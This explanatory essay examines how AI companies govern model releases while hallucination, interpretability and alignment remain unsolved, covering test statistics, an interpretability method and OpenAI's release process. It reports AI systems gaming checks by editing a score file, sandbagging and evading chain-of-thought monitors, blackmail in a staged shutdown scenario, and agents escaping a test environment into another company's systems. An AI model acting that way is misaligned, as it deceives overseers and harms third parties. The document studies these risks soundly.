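# Company self-governance of AI deployment when core safety problems are unsolved

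## What have AI companies said they have not solved?

Leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that they cannot make their models reliably truthful, fully explain them or guarantee that they behave as intended. These companies all build frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In most places, they do not need a public authority's approval to release one. They decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to use inside the company (internal deployment) or to offer to customers and the public (external deployment), under rules they write and apply themselves. This practice is called company self-governance of AI deployment, and it matters most for frontier models.

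In an early example, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that nobody in the field had solved the problem of hallucinations, the falsehoods that chatbots state with confidence. He was speaking on the CBS programme "60 Minutes" on 16 April 2023, a month after Google released its chatbot Bard to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the interviewer Scott Pelley asked whether Bard produced many hallucinations. Pichai said yes, that this was expected and that all models had the problem. He said it was a matter of "intense debate" whether it could be solved, though he expected progress. He also described part of the technology as a "black box", saying engineers had some ideas about how it worked but could not always tell why a model gave an answer or why it got one wrong.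 AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) covered the argument that followed that week about what chatbots could really do.

Pelley then asked how Google could turn a system loose on society without fully understanding it. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

This argument is weak. People can trust one another without a theory of the brain because they have long experience of how other people go wrong, and they can fall back on references, licences and courts. A month-old chatbot had almost none of these safeguards. A flaw in a model is also present in every copy of it, unlike one person's odd mistake.

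Pichai gave better reasons elsewhere in the interview. He said Google had launched Bard as a limited experiment and was holding back more advanced versions for further testing. User feedback would help it build stronger safety layers before it released more capable models, he said, and the public needed a chance to absorb and debate the technology. These reasons support a slow release over a fast one, but they assume that an early version does little enough harm for everyone to learn from it. That assumption was reasonable for a chatbot that invented book titles, but it is much less reasonable for some later systems.

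The candour also served a commercial purpose. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*, interpret the interview as part of a publicity campaign by a worried company, in which Pichai took a principled tone by emphasising his own product's faults. That is a reason to be wary of the tone, but the admission about hallucination still stands because CBS was able to check it for itself.

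### Hallucination, interpretability and alignment

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For the programme, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, asked Bard about inflation, and Bard wrote a short essay and recommended five books. CBS looked for the books some days later and found that none existed. One was *The Inflation Wars: A Modern History*, by Peter Temin. Daniel (2023) pointed out in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says 'hallucination problems' still plague A.I. tech* that Temin is a real MIT economist who has written more than a dozen books, and that this could easily have been one of them. A reader who knew the field a little would have been more likely to believe the book was real.

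Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A library catalogue can show whether Temin wrote *The Inflation Wars*, but not why Bard produced that title instead of one that Temin did write. To explain that, a researcher would have to trace what happened inside the model between the question and the reply. Pichai said the field lacked this knowledge.

Alignment is how reliably a model pursues the goals and respects the limits that its developer intended. An AI assistant asked to clear a crowded inbox fails at this if it deletes every unread message, including those from the bank, because it follows the literal request but crosses a limit its developer meant it to keep. In the interview, Pichai used "alignment" more broadly to mean the fit between AI systems and human values, including morality, and he wanted philosophers and social scientists to help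 work it out. The narrower sense is easier to test, but a model can follow its developer faithfully and still do harm if the developer wanted the wrong thing.

These problems can occur separately. A model might be truthful but unexplained, answering a thousand geography questions correctly while nobody can trace how it reached any of the answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which models write out an intention to cheat in their chain of thought, the working notes that a model produces before its answer. Anyone who reads the notes can see what the model is doing, but it still cheats. The notes are text and can leave things out, so they explain a model only in a looser sense than interpretability research aims for. Bard's reading list was entirely false, but producing it broke no limit that Google had set on what Bard was allowed to do.

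So a company can make progress on one of these problems without making progress on another. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

### The admissions of 2026

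Pichai was speaking in April 2023 about a chatbot that did not look up answers online, so his remarks are not evidence of how Google's current models perform. Google's rivals have since made broader admissions.

In October 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told *Fortune*, "We have not solved alignment," and said he believed that no other lab had either, as Mint reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He added that he gets nervous when he hears rumours of people who think they have solved it well enough to carry on training. The following month, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" while it researches new models, so it depends heavily on security and isolation to restrict what those models can reach.

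Anthropic gave the longest list on 26 October 2026, when it published its prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's summary, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. It also warned that users might get round its automated filters and monitoring, and that the filters might become outdated or be switched off by accident. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a hacking group, which it described as sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets worldwide. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

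Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The press put most emphasis on the warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the passage on measurement may matter more for release decisions, because the company could be judging more powerful models with worse measurements. Anthropic's models also write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so misaligned behaviour could damage the work meant to catch it. Flaws that pass from one model into the next would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to the extracts in CBS News' *Anthropic's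 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

US law requires companies to disclose risks before they sell shares, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. Even so, Anthropic's is long. Risk factors fill 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But a prospectus is also a sales document, which gives a company a reason to play risks down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic had done this to look like a normal company, by dealing with existential risk briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. Legal caution may explain some passages and salesmanship others. The list shows that Anthropic regards these failures as possible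 and as material to its investors, but not how likely they are.

### Frequent faults, unknown causes and severe risks

In these statements, AI companies admit three kinds of problem: a known and frequent fault, a lack of knowledge about causes, and a severe risk of uncertain size. Each calls for a different response.

Hallucination is a known fault, and it happens often enough that a company can measure its rate, publish it and see whether it falls. Customers can also decide where to accept the fault, perhaps when brainstorming a wedding speech but not when checking a drug dose. The sensible responses are to warn users, check answers, and keep the model out of work where a false answer would do serious harm. Google took this approach early on with a "Google it" button in Bard that led users to ordinary search.

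A long record of good behaviour covers only the conditions a model has met so far, and if nobody knows why it behaved well, nobody can be sure that it will do so in new ones. OpenAI ran into this problem when it set out to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. The right response is to research why models behave as they do and, in the meantime, to make more modest claims and keep wider margins of safety.

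Loss of control over a very capable system is a severe risk of uncertain size. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. People inside the industry disagree about the odds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Altman told *Fortune* that a 10% chance by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Altman's has a deadline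 and Amodei's, as reported, does not. There are also no past cases from which either man could derive a figure.

A company can deal with hallucinations by releasing a model, watching for errors and fixing them. Because even the first catastrophe must be avoided, a company facing that risk has to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to justify release, and hold the model back if it doesn't have that evidence.

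Arguments about AI safety often go wrong by confusing admissions of frequent faults with admissions of severe risks, which need different remedies. An executive who answers a question about catastrophe by saying that all software has bugs is treating a severe risk as a frequent fault. A critic who wants all development stopped because chatbots misquote books is making the opposite mistake. But a frequent fault can become more serious when a model is used differently. Bard's fabrications were a nuisance because a person had to act on a false answer before it could have any further effect. Developers now give AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) control of computers. If the same unreliable model were used this way, an error about which files it may delete would lead it to delete the wrong ones.

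### Self-regulation, voluntary restraint and the public

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. The central document is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A framework may set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful, such as a filter, a monitor or restricted access. When a developer releases a model, it publishes a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, called a system card or, at some companies, a model card.

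In May, OpenAI (2026) said that its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Self-regulation lets a company act years before a legislature does, but it also leaves the company free to drop any practice the law doesn't require. In September, OpenAI proposed extending the approach to the whole industry through common standards that frontier labs would build "with or without government support".

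A company can involve outsiders and still make the decisions itself. In an external audit, people from outside a company examine its models, controls or claims. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessment organisations in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, is to analyse models while OpenAI trains them.

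Voluntary restraint means delaying, limiting or cancelling a model's training or release when no law requires it. Google did this in 2023 when it held back the stronger versions of Bard, and OpenAI did so in 2026 with a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Restraint is different from having a framework, since a company can have an elaborate framework that never stops a release, or hold a model back on a hunch without any written rule. Altman says he would be happy to tell investors that he was acting "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will voluntarily admit embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

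Ordinary business decisions also carry risk, but AI companies' decisions are a public matter because people outside the company stand to lose. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quoted an Anthropic researcher who resigned that September as saying that the frontier labs were "gambling with our lives".

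Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so in a large enough disaster most of the loss would fall on people who never owned shares or used the chatbot. The company's own financial calculations will tend to leave out those people's losses, even if its staff are conscientious. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

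The companies say much the same. Pichai ended the 2023 interview by saying of these questions that "it's not for a company to decide". OpenAI wrote in a September 2026 post, covered by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, that whether to let AI systems improve themselves without human direction must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices". Altman and Brockman want society to settle how far AI may surpass human abilities. As InfoCom noted, their text does not say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, and until that is settled, the decision stays with the company.

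Holding a model back also affects people who had no say in the decision. If Anthropic and OpenAI are right that their systems could speed up cures for disease, those people include patients who would wait longer for a cure.

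## How much can testing make up for not understanding a model?

A company that cannot explain how a model works can still test it. Its staff give the model thousands of questions and tasks, count the failures, and use the count to predict how the model will behave with customers. This works well for common faults such as hallucination, but much less well for a failure that might happen once in a million uses. It can also mislead if the model behaves differently in tests than in real work.

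### Why models still hallucinate

Developers first train a model to imitate an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a well-trained base model should be expected to produce some falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true.

Their proof compares writing statements with the easier job of sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays, half of them true and half plausible but false. A language model can sort the pile if it labels a statement as true whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain cut-off. A model that sorts badly is giving some false statements too much probability, or some true ones too little, and this shows up as errors when it writes. The authors put a floor under the error rate:

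error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

Here δ is the gap between how much probability the model and its training text place above the cut-off. Both subtracted terms are usually small, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and because ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because birthdays follow no pattern. Einstein's appears many times in the training text, so models seldom get it wrong, but an obscure person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

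Other errors come from a weakness in the model, and a better model can fix them. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But such reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

Proofs like this depend on how they define a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), a later work on the theory, explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is correct. The 2025 proof counts plausible falsehoods as errors, which is closer to what customers complain about.

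The proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable, either. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Developers can try to teach a model this habit in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models discourages it.

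Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model can raise its expected score by guessing. If it has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly, it scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how confident a model needs to be before it answers. Call this threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p then expects this score from answering:

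p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula). At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain, but at 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

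"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. It argues that extra hallucination tests will achieve little while the main leaderboard benchmarks still reward guessing. Web search reduces hallucination, but when a search finds nothing conclusive, guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty.

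The incentive to guess is real, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" infers its effect from the scoring rules and reports no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced hallucination. The explanation also suits developers, and three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. A company chooses which scores to train for and advertise, so it could penalise wrong answers in its own training without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

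### What hallucination rates measure

One well-known test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, does penalise wrong answers. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. The test's hallucination rate is a separate figure. Of the questions the model did not get right, it is the share the model answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all.

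At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right. The table compares the models using published scores and simple arithmetic. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are based on scores Artificial Analysis published in the spring for an earlier set of questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
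|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 (earlier questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |

*Percentages are rounded, so rows may not add up to 100%.*

Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was higher, at 69%, because that rate covers only the questions it didn't get right, and it usually answered those incorrectly instead of leaving them unanswered.

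A model can also get a low rate by answering very few questions, and one that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Argon's 4% calls for similar caution because the model was not among the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

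Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. If wrong answers carry no penalty, Fable 5.1 beats Carbon by 68 points to 59 per hundred questions. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. At the 3-point penalty in the worked example, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, although either might do better if the questions included the penalty.

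Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, with 120 private tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. Each finished document is checked against the task's source material and gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. Because a long document offers many chances for error and a single serious one fails it, the failure rate on this test would not be comparable with the share of short factual questions that a model gets wrong.

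The trend within a single test is encouraging. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the highest score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later the highest score was 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Carbon and Fable 5.1 also differ widely in how often they decline to answer, which suggests that developers have considerable control over this fault.

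### What researchers can see inside a model

If researchers could read a model's computations as easily as its answers, they would depend less on counting failures. Researchers at Anthropic took a step towards this in July 2026.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers then revises. Only the last layer's activations translate directly into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a way to translate many of the earlier ones. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the words the model produced, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. They named the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, because a table of such sensitivities is called a Jacobian. For any activation, the J-lens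 gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce.

In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether the words that appear in the J-lens play a part in Claude's reasoning or only accompany it. They asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens partway through, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This is good evidence that the model uses these patterns to work out its answers.

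The method can also reveal misbehaviour. During Anthropic's pre-release checks, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens as the model typed the false numbers. Gurnee and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked high just as one of these models began its reply, but were almost absent from a normal model. However, the researchers already knew what was wrong with that model and which words to count, and someone looking for an unknown fault in a new model would not.

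Researchers still cannot see most of what a model does internally. The patterns the J-lens picks up never explained more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and typically about 25 were active at once. The lens can name only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, which is often a word or part of a word. It also doesn't show how the concepts relate, so a list containing "blackmail" and "executive" could mean that the model is planning a threat or that it has noticed one in somebody's email. Researchers cannot make sense of some lists at all.

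Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts when the researchers suppressed these patterns, so much of its processing happens outside them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass them. A word like "manipulation" in the J-lens is therefore a good reason to investigate, but its absence is weak evidence that a model is safe. Outsiders can check the method because Anthropic published the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

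A model's chain of thought, its written working notes, is much easier to inspect. Inspecting it became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

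OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra was concealing coded reasoning in innocent-looking text. It also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is reassuring only if the monitors were equally good at catching misbehaviour in both models. OpenAI's monitoring includes the chain of thought, so Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it wrote down less evidence of misbehaviour.

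Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now its chief scientist, foresaw this problem in 2025, when they put their names to a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Astra also uses a looped design, in which a model can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so do more work without writing anything down. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of checking alignment beyond the chain of thought. The J-lens is one candidate, but it has the gaps described above.

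### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests for some dangerous behaviour and the model passes every one. If the tests are independent and the model fails each with probability p, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.03%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%.

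Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives roughly the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible. After 10,000 clean tests, that rate is 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to tell. To show that failures happen less than once in a million uses, a company needs about 3 million clean tests, and for once in a billion it needs about 3 billion. A company might manage 3 million automated tests if each one is a short question, but is very unlikely to if each one is a coding project that takes an agent all day.

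Common faults are much easier to measure than rare ones. If a model gets 500 out of 10,000 factual questions wrong, its true error rate on questions of that kind is very probably between 4.6% and 5.4%.

Even the 0.03% limit depends on the quality of the tests. If the 10,000 tests were 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model's behaviour depended mainly on the scenario, the company would have closer to 100 independent tests and could rule out only failure rates above about 3%. If the graders noticed only half of the failures, the 0.03% limit would double. The limit also applies only to the unit the company tested. An agent that fails on 0.03% of its steps has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in a task of 1,000 steps.

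### Different uses and recognised tests

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions among the causes of error. They suggest that a question like "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text and may trip up some models. Customers constantly bring new kinds of work, and a developer can't randomly sample requests that nobody has made yet.

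Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose their requests at random. A wording that defeats a model's safeguards might be so unusual that millions of random tests would never include it. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to how much harm attackers can do.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Gurnee and colleagues studied this with a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to shut the assistant down the same day. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, and the model never attempted blackmail. If those 180 runs had been a fair sample of real situations, a tester could have been 95% confident that the blackmail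 rate was no higher than about 1.7%.

But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early in the prompt, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the model called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or about 7%. That is more than four times the limit the clean result seemed to establish.

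The experiment shows that recognising the test was one cause of the perfect record. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail 7% of real executives in that position, because customers don't use a model with some of its internal patterns switched off, and the change may have had other effects. Even then, the model declined in 167 of the 180 runs, and the researchers found that it reasoned from ethical principles. Outside testers, like a company's own staff, face the problem that a model may recognise the test, and running the same scenario another 10,000 times would not solve it.

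Deliberate underperformance would affect tests of ability in a similar way. A company testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack has to assume that the model is performing as well as it can. OpenAI's results for Astra show that a model can do badly on purpose without its monitors detecting it, at least when instructed to.

### Can trials replace an explanation?

Doctors often use treatments they cannot explain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should accept AI on the same terms. He was replying to critics who thought doctors should prefer a simpler system they could understand, even if it made more mistakes.

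London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons removed far more breast tissue than they needed to because they believed, based on a theory of how cancer spreads, that this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. London argued that a blanket preference for simpler systems is a "lethal prejudice" when a more accurate one is available, because patients suffer from the extra mistakes.

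Critics reply that an unexplained system can hide a dangerous flaw. In a well-known example, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in its data, but only because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the system to decide who could go home might have killed some of them. London replied that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the danger came from using it to answer a different question. The remedy, in London's view, was to specify each system's task and test it on that task.

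London's warning about convincing explanations applies to interpretability too. A list of words from the J-lens may not show the model's real motive, even if it seems to. The "spider" and "ant" experiment is persuasive because the researchers changed the pattern and checked what happened to the answer, which is the kind of evidence London asks for.

London wanted more than good test results. He wanted regulators to limit each system to tasks for which trials had shown that it was accurate and reliable, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on varied data and find out where it fails. Before doctors rely on it, a trial should compare it with current practice and measure what happens to patients. Hospitals should then keep checking its accuracy as conditions change.

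General-purpose models meet some of these conditions. Tests in many fields show where they fail. Checks after release can be better than in medicine, because a developer can watch its model in use, while a drug company cannot observe as closely what its pills do inside each patient. OpenAI, for example, monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with software tools.

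General-purpose models don't meet the most important condition, which is having a specific task. Companies sell the same model for drafting contracts, answering medical questions and running software, and customers keep finding new uses. Most benchmarks also measure only the quality of the answer. OpenAI's HealthBench grades 5,000 health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote, but a good grade doesn't show that patients would recover sooner. Developers also regularly change their models and the tools around them, whereas a drug stays the same. London didn't need to ask whether a product could tell when it was being tested, because neither aspirin nor the image classifiers he had in mind could do so.

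A customer can meet far more of his conditions than the developer can. A hospital could use one fixed version of a model only to spot missing information in discharge letters, and have a nurse check each result. It could compare the letters and the patients' later health with those from wards that don't use the model. If the trial went well, the hospital would have good reason to use the model without understanding it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

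The comparison with medicine is weakest for catastrophic risks. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can miss a side effect that kills one person in 2,000. Regulators accept this because they can monitor the drug after approval and withdraw it once the first deaths are discovered. A company could handle many model failures in the same way, but not an irreversible loss of control.

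## How does a company decide whether to release a model?

Before releasing a frontier model, a large AI developer usually tests it for a short list of dangerous abilities and then judges whether its safeguards are good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that companies' safety frameworks typically call for them to test at set times, avoid underestimating what a model can do, and halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the right safeguards are ready. The frameworks differ more in who makes the final decision.

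OpenAI has described its process in detail, and its GPT-6 Astra model went through most of the steps in August and September 2026.

### Which dangers OpenAI tests for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

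| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish using laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
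| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI chose these categories using five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to harm, and that harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability, and the danger must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and now deals with it through other rules.

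In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company appears not to have published a replacement by early December, and the process it described in November still relied on the same internal bodies.

### From test results to a decision

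OpenAI begins with automated tests that it can run on every new model, and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could do with the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. If OpenAI suspects that a model is underperforming on purpose, it must either correct for this or make a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability.

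Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior OpenAI employees. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask experts to investigate further, such as through a laboratory study or an outside assessment. It considers all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a high score doesn't automatically stop a release. This lets the group correct for a faulty test, but it also lets the group explain away an inconvenient result.

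Astra's early results were so strong that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

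OpenAI had never placed a model at this level. Under the 2025 framework, it was supposed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would meet a "Critical standard". It had not written that standard in 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. But it already had Astra when it announced the rewrite, and it set out the required safeguards on 1 September, two days before the release began. A company that sets its standard this late has to decide how much safety is enough while a valuable product is waiting to be released.

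To choose safeguards, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm and match each with protective measures and a way to test them. They consider malicious users and misaligned models separately. Against a hacker, for example, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors would catch the hacker in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, OpenAI might argue that the model cannot carry out an attack alone, reliably follows instructions, or lacks access to the systems it would need.

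Staff describe these safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report, which also covers the evidence of how well they work, any gaps in that evidence and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

The group cannot stop a release. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The company's leadership chooses the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement among them. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information.

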